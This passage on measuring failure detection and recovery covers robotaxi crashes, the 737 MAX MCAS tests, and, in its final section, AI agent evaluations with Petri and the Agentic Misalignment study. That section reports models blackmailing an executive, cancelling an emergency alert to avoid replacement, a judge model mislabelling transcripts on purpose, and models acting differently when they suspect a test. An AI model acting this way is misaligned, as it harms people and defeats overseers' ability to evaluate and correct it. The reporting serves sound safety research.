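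| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body resists the movement |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good |

Exponent's conclusions about the first impact are hard to reconcile. It calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented the collision. Yet it concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the robotaxi had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, more than two seconds earlier. The first conclusion is supported by a calculation of stopping distance and brake delay, so it deserves more weight. Exponent's estimate that a human driver would probably have hit her is more convincing, because people typically need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect.

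The robotaxi's program caused the second movement. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over to the outermost lane, out of traffic, after a side impact. The program chose between the two based on where its sensors had last located the object. Just before impact, the laser scanners detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the program classified the collision as a side impact.

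Even then the robotaxi should have stayed still, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so it drove on to look for a better place to stop, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The program briefly detected her legs but never identified or tracked them.

In Tempe, the changing labels contributed heavily to the accident. In San Francisco, changing labels did not affect the car's second movement, because Cruise's collision program treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person. This was a sensible precaution, but it did not help when the program had the person's position wrong.

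The robotaxi was trying to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable stopped position and does not guarantee minimal risk. He argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where everyone is, including anyone underneath it. A short wait for remote staff would have helped here. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have preferred quick pullovers because its stranded robotaxis had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic.

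### When the clock starts and stops

Time to detect and time to recover depend on three moments: the start of the failure, $t_f$, its recognition by the system or a supervisor, $t_d$, and the lasting return to a safe state, $t_s$. In symbols,

$$T_{\text{detect}} = t_d - t_f, \qquad T_{\text{recover}} = t_s - t_d.$$

The supervisor may be a test operator, a remote assistant, a pilot or, for an AI agent, another program that monitors it.

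The time to detect depends on which event it is measured from. In Tempe, the program recognised the danger 4.4 seconds after the first radar return, 2.7 seconds after the woman entered the neighbouring lane, and 0.3 seconds after it first placed her partly in the car's lane. A company could truthfully report any of the three as its time to detect. Testers therefore need to specify the start event in the safety requirement before they run the test.

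The stop event is better defined as the first moment when the program produces an estimate that would make it act, such as "this object will cross my path". A sensor return should not count, and neither should a label such as "bicycle".

Car manufacturers have a standard for part of this. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines a fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) quotes the definition as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. Detection and reaction must both fit inside it:

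$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{recover}} \le T_{\text{FTTI}}.$$

A safety manual from the chip maker Texas Instruments applies this rule to a microcontroller, which has to check itself often enough to find a fault and reach a safe state before the interval ends.

The interval is hard to find because it is a minimum. A failed brake sensor may be harmless for a minute on an empty road but for only half a second behind a lorry, and the shorter time sets the limit. Adversarial search is well suited to looking for the worst situation, but if the search misses it, the calculated interval will be too long. Engineers also have to decide when a situation becomes hazardous, and *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* describes current practice for this as subjective. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) adds that the standard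 calls for dividing the interval into parts but gives very little guidance on how.

The interval also starts with a fault, but neither accident had an obvious one. Uber's program reported no sensor or system failures on the trip, and Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault in the Cruise car that could have contributed to the accident. The weakness in such cases is a design that is inadequate for the situation, which Koopman calls a functional insufficiency. A tester then has to start timing from an external event, such as a person stepping into the road.

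### How soon safety returns and how long it lasts

The Cruise car returned to a standstill 1.78 seconds after the impact, which looks like a quick recovery. It lasted 0.05 seconds. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose a measure that captures both numbers. Let $\varphi$ be a safety requirement, such as "the car is standing still". A system is resilient if it meets the requirement again within a deadline $\alpha$ and then keeps meeting it for at least a time $\beta$. In the notation of signal temporal logic, a language for stating requirements about measurements over time, this is

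$$\neg\varphi \;\mathbf{U}_{[0,\alpha]}\; \mathbf{G}_{[0,\beta)}\,\varphi.$$

In words, $\varphi$ stays false until some moment within $\alpha$, and from that moment it is true throughout a period of length $\beta$. Chen and colleagues then score each run with a pair of numbers,

$$\bigl(\alpha - t_{\text{rec}},\;\; t_{\text{dur}} - \beta\bigr),$$

where $t_{\text{rec}}$ is the time until the requirement first holds again and $t_{\text{dur}}$ is how long it then holds. If a tester gives a car three seconds to stop after hitting someone and requires it to stay still for a minute, the Cruise car scores $(1.22, -59.95)$. It stopped more than a second early, then moved off almost a minute too soon.

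The formula counts only the first recovery. The Cruise car would have met a looser requirement, that it begin a full minute at a standstill at some point within ten seconds, because it made its final stop at 8.8 seconds. The dragging would not have counted against it.

Keeping two numbers makes some runs hard to rank. A run that scores $(-2, 3)$ recovered two seconds late but stayed safe for three seconds longer than required, while a run that scores $(1, 1)$ met both requirements with a second to spare. Comparing the pairs number by number doesn't rank these runs, because each is better in one respect. Chen and colleagues therefore first compare how many requirements each run met, which puts $(1, 1)$ ahead. A follow-up, *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), uses the same ordering to help choose a control strategy.

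Here $t_{\text{rec}}$ is measured from the violation, so it includes both detection and recovery. This helps when a system recovers without recognising what went wrong. The Cruise car stopped because its wheel speeds didn't match, and its software never detected that a person was underneath. Its time to detect her is therefore undefined, but the dangerous movement still lasted seven seconds, four before the mismatch triggered a stop and three while the car slowed down. According to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet without the mismatch.

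The measures also apply to a company. One of Cruise's remote assistants saw the car pulling over within seconds, but the company's crisis team learned of the dragging more than six hours later. Cruise kept its other cars on the road with the same software. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and after completing a risk assessment two days later, Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet, which puts the fleet's time to recover at more than three weeks.

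### The price of fewer false alarms

A car that brakes hard for every false alarm will eventually cause a crash, and Uber's one-second suppression of braking was a crude way to prevent this. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars in the 18 months before Tempe, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not attribute these collisions to false alarms, but they show why a developer would worry about sudden braking.

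Statisticians study this trade-off as change detection. A detector receives a stream of measurements $x_1, x_2, \dots$ whose distribution changes from $f_0$ to $f_1$ when a fault starts. A standard method, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running score:

$$W_n = \max\!\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \log\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right).$$

Each measurement that fits the faulty distribution better raises the score, and each that fits the healthy one better lowers it, though never below zero. The detector sounds an alarm when the score reaches a threshold $h$. In a healthy system, the mean time between false alarms grows at least exponentially with $h$. In a faulty one, the score rises by a roughly constant amount per measurement, so the delay grows only in proportion to $h$. For rare false alarms this gives

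$$\text{mean delay} \approx \frac{\log \gamma}{K},$$

where $\gamma$ is the mean number of measurements between false alarms and $K$ is the average rise per measurement after the fault. $K$, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how distinguishable the fault is. In 1971 the American mathematician Gary Lorden proved that, when false alarms are rare, no detector can have a substantially shorter worst-case delay.

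Take a sensor that makes ten measurements per second, with normally distributed noise, and a fault that shifts the average reading. If the shift is $\delta$ standard deviations, then $K = \delta^2/2$, and the formula gives these delays:

| Size of the shift | One false alarm per hour | One false alarm per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 0.5 s | 0.9 s |
| 1 standard deviation | 2.1 s | 3.5 s |
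| Half a standard deviation | 8.4 s | 13.9 s |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer lengthens the delay by only about two-thirds, while halving the shift makes the delay four times as long. If a detector is too slow, a better sensor will therefore usually help more than a lower threshold. On average, both detectors for a shift of one standard deviation would fit within the 4.0 seconds available to Uber's car under the simpler calculation, but neither detector for a shift of half a standard deviation would.

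If each car has one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving, a fleet of 950 cars would average nearly one for every hour that all of them were driving. Developers of large fleets therefore need much higher thresholds than they would choose from testing a single car.

Uber's design had two flaws that a running score avoids. Its program discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever the label changed, which is like resetting the score to zero just as the evidence builds up. The suppression also lasted one second however strong the evidence was, whereas a detector using Page's method waits a long time when the evidence is weak and acts almost at once when it is overwhelming.

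After the crash, Uber phased out the suppression, let the car brake to soften an unavoidable impact, and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. It reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, where the car needs only about 9 metres to stop at the same braking limit. This result does not show how often the new design would brake needlessly at 45 mph.

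The formula is a guide rather than a prediction for a real car. It assumes that measurements are independent, but successive camera frames usually share the same errors, so ten frames provide less evidence than ten independent measurements would. It also assumes that the engineer knows how the fault will change the measurements, but nobody had a distribution of measurements for a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into the lane.

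### Measuring the times by fault injection

To measure either time, a tester has to know exactly when the failure started. Fault injection makes this possible because the tester causes the fault. Partway through a simulated drive, the tester switches on a fault, such as a frozen camera image or a wheel sensor that reads 10% too low. The simulator records when the system detects the fault, when it reaches a safe state and how long it stays there. The tester repeats this with other faults, at other moments and in other traffic. The tester also needs runs without any fault, because otherwise a detector that sounds an alarm all the time would get a perfect score.

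Suppose a tester injects 100 faults and watches each run for 10 seconds. The system detects 80 of them, after 0.5 seconds on average, and misses the other 20. The mean over the detected faults is 0.5 seconds. If the tester counts each missed fault as 10 seconds, the mean becomes

$$\frac{80 \times 0.5 + 20 \times 10}{100} = 2.4 \text{ seconds}.$$

Neither figure is the true mean. The first leaves out the undetected faults, which matter most, and the second depends on how long the tester watched. If the tester had watched for a minute and the same 20 faults had still gone undetected, the capped mean would be 12.4 seconds. The scores that Chen and colleagues define also depend on the length of the recording, because they count the rest of the recording as the recovery time for a run that never recovers.

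The mean over detected faults can improve when a system gets worse. Suppose ten of the 80 detected faults took 1.5 seconds each, and a software update makes the system miss those ten. That mean falls from 0.5 to 0.36 seconds, while the number of missed faults rises from 20 to 30.

Some faults are still undetected when a test run ends, just as some patients are still alive when a medical study ends. Medical researchers handle this with a survival curve, and testers can too. The curve $S(t)$ gives the share of faults still undetected $t$ seconds after they began. In the example, it starts at 100%, falls to 20% as the system detects 80 of the 100 faults, and then stays flat. It stops at 10 seconds, when the runs end, because what happens later is unknown.

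Runs often end at different times, for instance because a simulated drive reaches its destination. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which dates from 1958, takes this into account:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of faults detected at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number still undetected and under observation just before then. Suppose a system detects four of ten faults at 0.5 seconds. Two runs end at 1 second with the fault still undetected, and the system detects one of the remaining four at 2 seconds. The estimated share still undetected is $0.6 \times 0.75 = 45\%$. Counting the two short runs as misses would give 50%, and throwing them out would give 37.5%.

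The estimator assumes that runs end for reasons unrelated to detection. A crash breaks this assumption, because an undetected fault may have caused it. Treating a crashed run like one that reached its destination makes the system look better than it is. If a run crashes before the system detects the fault, the tester should count that fault as never detected.

A survival curve also shows the most useful number, the share of faults still undetected when the allowed time runs out. With the 4.0 seconds from Tempe as the limit, the system in the first example fails for 20% of the faults. An average can hide such failures. Suppose one detector always takes 1.5 seconds, while another takes 0.2 seconds for 95% of faults and misses the rest. If each miss is counted as 10 seconds, the second detector has the better mean, 0.69 seconds, even though it misses one fault in 20 and the first detects every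 fault within the limit.

Showing that late detections are rare takes many runs. With 20 late detections out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 13% to 29%. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3,000 randomly chosen faults with no late detections to show that the share is below one in 1,000.

### Faults that nobody injected

Those 3,000 successes would apply only to the kinds of fault the tester injected, in the same proportions. Suppose the 80 detected faults in the example were all dead sensors, which are easy to notice, and the 20 missed ones were all slightly wrong readings. If wrong readings make up 80% of the faults on the road, the system will miss 80% of faults instead of 20%. Developers may also tune a detector on the same faults they later use to test it, in which case the measured times will understate how long other faults take.

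Two errors together caused the dragging in San Francisco. The program incorrectly identified where the collision had occurred, and the map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place. If either error had been corrected, the car would probably have stayed where it was. A tester who injected each error separately might therefore have recorded two safe outcomes. Testing pairs of faults is often feasible in simulation, since 100 faults form 4,950 pairs, which one machine can test in about 41 hours at 30 seconds per pair. But both errors mattered only because a person was lying under the car, so the tester would also have had to include that person in the simulation.

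Cruise's staff found the accident hard to imagine even after it had happened. Koopman reports that they called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash an "insane hypothetical". He replies that a developer's sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. It would be enough for a tester to ask what the car does when someone is lying against its front bumper, without foreseeing the Nissan or any other way they might have got there.

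A detector can catch some faults that nobody foresaw if it uses different evidence from the system it checks. Cruise's tracking system had lost the pedestrian, and the collision program used the same tracking data, so it made the same error. A check based on wheel sensors, which did not depend on tracking, ended the dragging, but it was slow because Cruise had designed it for a vehicle malfunction. A rule requiring the car to stop at once and call for help if it met unexplained resistance just after a collision might have acted at 3.8 seconds, when the wheel slipped, two seconds before the check did.

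Cruise recalled 950 vehicles over this fault, which it described, in words quoted in an NHTSA investigation summary, as an unwanted pullover that could follow a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground. In its recall filing with NHTSA, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of the fault once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total. At the estimated rate, the chance of even one such collision over that distance was between 5% and 39%, so ordinary road testing would probably not have revealed the fault.

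## The Boeing 737 MAX: a simulated fault simpler than the real one

A tester who injects a fault has to choose where it enters the system. While developing the 737 MAX airliner, Boeing injected one at the tail. A simulator tilted the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, who regained control. In service, a faulty sensor started the same movement and also set off several warnings at once. This happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

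### One sensor, repeated commands

A pilot raises an airliner's nose by pulling back the control column, which moves hinged panels on the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. To avoid having to keep pulling, the pilot then changes the angle of the whole stabilizer, which is called trimming. On the 737, switches on the column control an electric trim motor. A wheel beside each pilot turns as the stabilizer moves, and pilots can also move the stabilizer by cranking the wheel by hand.

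The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that trimmed the nose down in that situation. MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were retracted, and it took the angle of attack from a single sensor.

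MCAS stopped when the pilots used their trim switches, but it trimmed the nose down again if the measured angle was still high five seconds later. With a working sensor this rarely mattered, because the angle fell as the nose came down. But a sensor stuck at a high reading never showed the angle falling, so MCAS followed each correction by the pilots with another nose-down command. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the left sensor on the Lion Air flight read about 20° higher than the right one, and the difference on the Ethiopian flight was 59°.

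At low speed, one activation could move the stabilizer by 2.5°. At 0.27° per second this took just over nine seconds, which matches the first activations on the two flights. Suppose that the pilots let every activation run to its limit, then remove a fraction $f$ of the accumulated error. The error left after each round is

$$e_{n+1} = (1-f)\,(e_n + 2.5^\circ), \qquad e_0 = 0.$$

Pilots who remove all of the error after each activation start the next with none, but those who remove only half are left with 1.25° after the first activation, 1.9° after the second and eventually almost 2.5°. By then, each new activation takes the error to nearly 5° before they respond. In a test with one activation, they would never have faced more than 2.5°.

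### What Boeing simulated

Boeing's pilots assessed unintended MCAS activation in an engineering simulator. The test moved the simulated stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The trim wheel turned, the column became heavier and the nose went down. Boeing told the NTSB that it was evaluating the pilots' response regardless of the cause, so it did not simulate a faulty sensor.

A faulty sensor would also have set off the stick shaker, which shakes the control column to warn that the wing is about to lose lift. The pilots would have seen messages that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. None of these warnings appeared in the test or in the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed.

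Boeing first ran these tests in 2012, when MCAS could move the stabilizer by only 0.6°. In March 2016, Boeing raised the limit at low speed to 2.5°. According to the NTSB, pilots reassessed the hazard in the simulator after this change and the rating stayed the same, but accounts conflict on whether they faced the full 2.5°. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had also discussed repeated activation, and judged it no worse than a single activation because they assumed pilots would trim away each movement.

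The rating was "major", which meant that the failure could reduce control or increase the crew's workload. The two more serious categories are "hazardous" and "catastrophic". By the usual numerical targets, a major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. Regulators also do not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure.

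The test left out the cause of the fault and produced a major rating. Boeing therefore did not have to analyse the component faults that could trigger MCAS and their effects in the cockpit, as a hazardous or catastrophic rating would have required.

At this step, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement from the wheel, the flight path or the force on the column, and would promptly trim the force away. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would treat it as a runaway stabilizer, an emergency for which they memorise a procedure that includes switching off the trim motor. FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume that a pilot acts immediately to reduce such forces, and Boeing used a response time of three seconds, much like the fixed delays in the ACAS X tests. The rating did not include the probability that a crew would fail to respond correctly.

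### What the crews did

A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the same faulty sensor the previous evening and landed safely. Times in the table are measured from the first MCAS activation.

| Flight | Trim motor switched off | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 43, 28 October 2018 | after about 3 min 40 s | landed at its destination |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | never | crashed after 9 min 21 s |
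| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | after about 37 s | crashed after about 3 min 43 s |

Boeing's assumed reaction time was close. On flight 610, the captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first moved the stabilizer. Boeing was wrong about the next step. The captain used the trim switches only after about ten seconds, and neither pilot identified a runaway stabilizer.

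The crew also had other problems to diagnose. The stick shaker had started as the aircraft lifted off, almost two minutes before MCAS activated, and the captain called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The first officer needed more than three and a half minutes to find the checklist and start reading it. Air traffic control, which knew only of a "flight control problem", gave the crew eight heading changes.

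MCAS also differed from the continuous runaway that Boeing expected pilots to recognise, because it stopped when the captain trimmed and then started again. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped nose-down electric trim, but on the MAX it did not stop MCAS. The pilots could not have known this, because their manuals did not mention MCAS. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which investigated the MAX, one design objective was that experienced 737 pilots should need only "Level B" training, which involves no simulator.

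The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. About a minute before the crash, he handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed. MCAS then activated four times, trimming the nose down for a total of 23 seconds. After the first of these activations began, the first officer trimmed the nose up for only 10 seconds. The stabilizer moved by about 5°. The pull on the column reached 103 pounds, while the regulations allow at most 75 pounds for a short two-handed effort.

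The Ethiopian crew came closer to the expected response. The captain partly corrected the first activation about three seconds after it ended. The first officer then suggested switching off the trim motor, and the captain agreed, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. Their diagnosis was right, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim.

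### Forewarned and surprised pilots

Boeing tested whether pilots could recover from a trim fault they were there to evaluate. An airline crew would first have to discover the fault among other warnings, so the test could measure part of the time to recover but gave almost no information about the time to detect.

In an experiment published in 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues presented 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with emergencies such as a stall or an engine failure, sometimes in the familiar form used in training and sometimes unexpectedly. The pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way to the familiar form, but when the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely.

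Boeing could have injected the fault at the sensor instead. If the simulated sensor had read 20° too high from take-off, the stick shaker, the disagreement messages and the repeated trimming would all have followed without anyone having to think of them. The pilots should have been ordinary airline crews who did not know what was coming. Such a test is expensive because each crew can be surprised only once. By the rule of three, about 300 crews would have to complete the test without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100 would fail.

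Software could search the technical part of the problem much more easily, by varying the size of the sensor error, the moment it appears and the speed of the aircraft. But a search also needs a model of the pilots, and if that model always trimmed fully after three seconds, the simulated aircraft would have survived every MCAS activation. The NTSB cites a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry, which found that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019, but certification did not require them.

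### The case that a trained crew could have recovered

The crew of Lion Air 43 faced the same fault as the crew that crashed the next morning. The captain compared the instruments, gave control to the first officer, whose instruments were working, and eventually switched off the trim motor. They flew on to Jakarta with the stick shaker still active. Their flight shows that a crew could recover using the existing procedure, without knowing about MCAS.

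They had two advantages. The captain knew before departure that engineers had just replaced the sensor, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit noticed that the aircraft was diving while the captain was looking down for the handbook.

The argument is stronger for the Ethiopian crew, because pilots had been warned by then. On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued a directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to switch off the trim motor and leave it off. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that, according to the Ethiopian investigators, the crew knew of Boeing's instructions. The NTSB argued that if the crew had followed the procedure as described, they would have used the electric trim to reduce the force on the column. They also left the engines at take-off thrust, which increased the aircraft's speed and the forces. The final Ethiopian report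 left out the American comments, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself.

These criticisms are fair, but they do not justify the hazard rating. One crew's survival shows that a fault is survivable, but a rating that depends on pilots requires nearly every crew to survive, including tired and inexperienced ones. Two of the three flights known to have had this fault crashed. With so few flights, the 95% confidence interval for the share that would crash runs from 9% to 99%, and two of the three flights were in the same aircraft. Even 9% would be far too high for a failure that the rating allowed up to once in 100,000 flight hours.

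After the first crash, the FAA made a more cautious estimate, which Peter DeFazio, then chair of the House committee, disclosed in 2019. The FAA assumed that 99 of 100 crews would follow the directive and respond correctly within ten seconds, but still predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not correct the design. The Ethiopian crew took almost four times as long as the FAA had assumed.

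### A trim wheel that was too easy to turn

After switching off the motor, the Ethiopian pilots had to crank the wheel by hand. They were pulling back on the column to keep the nose up, and this and their speed put a load on the stabilizer that made it harder to move. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* gives the manufacturer's calculation that turning the wheel at 340 knots required 42 to 53 pounds of force. Correcting the 2.5° error would have taken 40 turns. Both pilots strained at the wheel and said it was not working.

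The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so the trim motor was evidently on again. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down, and the aircraft dived.

Training simulators had made this part of the procedure too easy. In May 2019, Africanews' *Boeing says it has corrected simulator software of 737 MAX jets* (2019) reported that Boeing had changed the software to simulate the force on the wheel more accurately. A month later, according to IndustryWeek's *Boeing Updates Older 737 Simulators in Wake of Fatal Max Crashes* (2019), Boeing was also updating simulators for the previous generation of 737s, because they too simulated forces inaccurately. Many MAX pilots had trained on that generation.

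This weakens the argument that the existing procedure was enough. A crew could follow it up to the last step and find the wheel almost immovable, after training in a simulator where it turned easily. Accurate training might not have saved the Ethiopian flight, since pilots who knew the true force would still have had to overcome it. But they might have used the electric trim for longer before switching it off.

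The error was avoidable, because engineers can measure the force on a trim wheel or calculate it, as Boeing did for the investigators.

### Simulating a full stall

Good flight data barely exist for some manoeuvres, such as a full stall, in which air no longer flows smoothly over the wing and the wing loses much of its lift. The aircraft may shake, roll without warning or respond weakly to its controls. Nobody would practise a full stall in an airliner for training. Manufacturers' test pilots do stall airliners for certification, but they recover promptly, so data from beyond the stall are scarce.

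For years airlines taught pilots to recover at the first warning of a stall, before the wing had stalled. In February 2009 the captain of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo, New York, pulled back on the control column when the stick shaker activated. This caused a full stall, and 50 people died in the crash. Congress ordered better stall training, and since March 2019 the FAA has required American airlines to train pilots in full stalls in a simulator.

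In 2016 the FAA set standards for those simulators. The aerodynamic model must extend at least 10° beyond the angle of attack at which the wing stalls. Where flight data are unavailable, developers can use wind-tunnel tests and engineering calculations. A pilot who has experienced stalls in that aircraft type or a similar one then flies the simulator and judges whether it behaves realistically. European regulators take a similar approach.

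An expert can notice that a simulator shakes too little or drops its nose too gently. But the expert has probably felt only the first few seconds of a stall, under test conditions, and can't judge the parts that nobody has flown. An expert's approval is therefore weak evidence that the model correctly predicts how much height an airliner would lose, or whether it would recover from a deep stall.

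The regulators' decision is still reasonable, because the training doesn't require as accurate a model as such a prediction would. Pilots need to recognise a stall and push the nose down, even when the ground is near and their instinct is to pull up. That response is right for a wide range of stall behaviour, so pilots can still learn it from a model that is somewhat wrong.

Training with a badly inaccurate simulation can lead pilots to do the opposite of what they should. American Airlines trained its pilots with a simulator exercise that exaggerated how far another aircraft's wake could roll an airliner. In November 2001, one of its Airbus jets flew into a wake over New York, and the first officer moved the rudder from side to side so hard that the tail fin broke off. The crash killed 265 people, and investigators named the training programme as a contributing factor.

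### What changed after the crashes

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too high. It can no longer move the stabilizer further than pilots can counter with the column alone. Pilots must complete simulator training before flying the MAX. The new design depends much less on pilots diagnosing a fault quickly, which is a more reliable improvement than a better estimate of how quickly they respond.

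A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA often delegates parts of certification to the manufacturer's staff. Under the act, it may not delegate the review of a safety assessment until it has itself examined and validated the assumptions about human behaviour. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The FAA's *N 8110.120*, a notice to its certification staff, counts as safety-critical any handling problem that would break the rules if software did not correct it, which fits the problem MCAS was added to correct.

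The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) sets common criteria for assessing aircraft systems, including flight controls. The rule took effect on 26 September 2024, and accompanying guidance replaced a 1988 version. Common criteria make it harder to assess one system more leniently than another, but they don't remove the need to find out how real crews respond.

Much of the detailed work on that question has come from the industry. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) reviewed the official recommendations made after the crashes, including those on pilot response times and the choice of test pilots. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* page lists a December 2024 method for predicting what errors a crew might make and how serious they would be. A year later, *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) proposed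 a step-by-step way to choose representative pilots. GAMA submitted it to the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian regulators, but manufacturers have to follow it only if a regulator adopts it.

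## AI agents in invented life-threatening situations

Boeing's test pilots knew which fault was coming, so their responses were a poor guide to how an airline crew would react. Tests of AI agents have a similar weakness, because an agent may detect that it is being tested and act differently than it would in real use.

An AI agent of this kind is a language model, a program that generates text, with access to tools such as an email account, a company's files or a web browser. It acts by writing messages and commands, and sees the results as text. Testers can therefore simulate its entire environment in text. They invent the colleagues, the inbox and the emergency, and if someone dies, a line of text reports the death. The simulation doesn't have to model brakes or laser scanners, so it largely avoids the differences between simulated and real hardware that troubled the car tests. The main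 question is whether the agent makes the same decisions as it would if the people were real.

### An auditor, a target and a judge

In October 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Petri, a tool that automates such tests. A run begins with a short instruction from a researcher, for example to find out whether an agent hides a mistake from its employer. A language model called the auditor turns the instruction into a scenario for the agent under test, called the target. The auditor then simulates everything the target deals with, including users and the results of commands. At the end, another language model, the judge, scores the transcript against a fixed list of criteria. The documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, offers more than 170 ready-made instructions.

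Petri performs an adversarial search because the auditor reads each reply before it writes the next message. The auditor can also roll the conversation back and try something else, much as the ACAS X search restarted an encounter to return to an earlier second. The judge's score replaces the safety margin, though it is far cruder than a distance in metres.

The space of scenarios is also much harder to cover. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{400}$ possible 100-word messages. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but nobody has a good way to divide the rest into categories that a tester could check one by one. There is also no statistical model of them like the one built from radar recordings of American airspace. Testers can therefore find failures by searching, but they can't estimate how likely those failures are.

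Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI developer controls the tool.

Since a language model does the judging, researchers have to check its judgments, usually by reading transcripts themselves. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) also gave judges 18 transcripts with a known answer. In each one, a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example to help with a system for the surveillance of citizens. The judge only had to label whether the model had followed the instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

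One version of the prompt added that developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage such behaviour in future models. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When the prompt attached the same consequence to the label "compliant" instead, the error rate fell to 16.7%. In some of its written reasoning, the judge acknowledged the refusal and then chose the wrong label to protect behaviour it considered right.

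Judges from other developers made fewer errors in the first version (11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). But the transcripts concerned values that Claude models tend to defend, and different transcripts might have misled a different judge. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, but it then returned no usable label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused to. When the consequence was left out altogether, the judge was still wrong in 27.8% of calls. A failure rate from an automated judge means little until someone has tested that judge, with the same prompt, on similar transcripts with known answers.

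### The trapped executive

The best-known tests of this kind date from June 2025, before Petri. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the emails revealed that the company was about to replace the agent and that the man responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, according to Fortune (2025). The rate was 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

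In another scenario, as the software developer Simon Willison summarises it, the executive was stuck in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and an automatic alert had gone out to the emergency services. The agent could cancel the alert, a power the company had provided for drills, according to VentureBeat. Most of the models used it to let the executive die, which prevented their own replacement.

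The researchers also checked whether the agent believed the situation was real. In a variant of the blackmail scenario, they told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. This comparison covers only the blackmail scenario. It also does not prove that believing it was in a test made the model less likely to blackmail, because the researchers grouped the runs by the model's own statements.

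If the belief did cause it, a measured failure rate depends heavily on how often the agent recognises the test. Let $r$ be the share of test runs in which it does. The tester then measures

$$P_{\text{test}} = 0.551\,(1-r) + 0.065\,r.$$

An agent that recognises half of its tests as tests fails 31% of them, and one that recognises 90% fails 11%. Both would blackmail someone in 55% of the situations they believed were real, but the second looks almost three times as safe because it recognises more of its tests.

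### What newer models do

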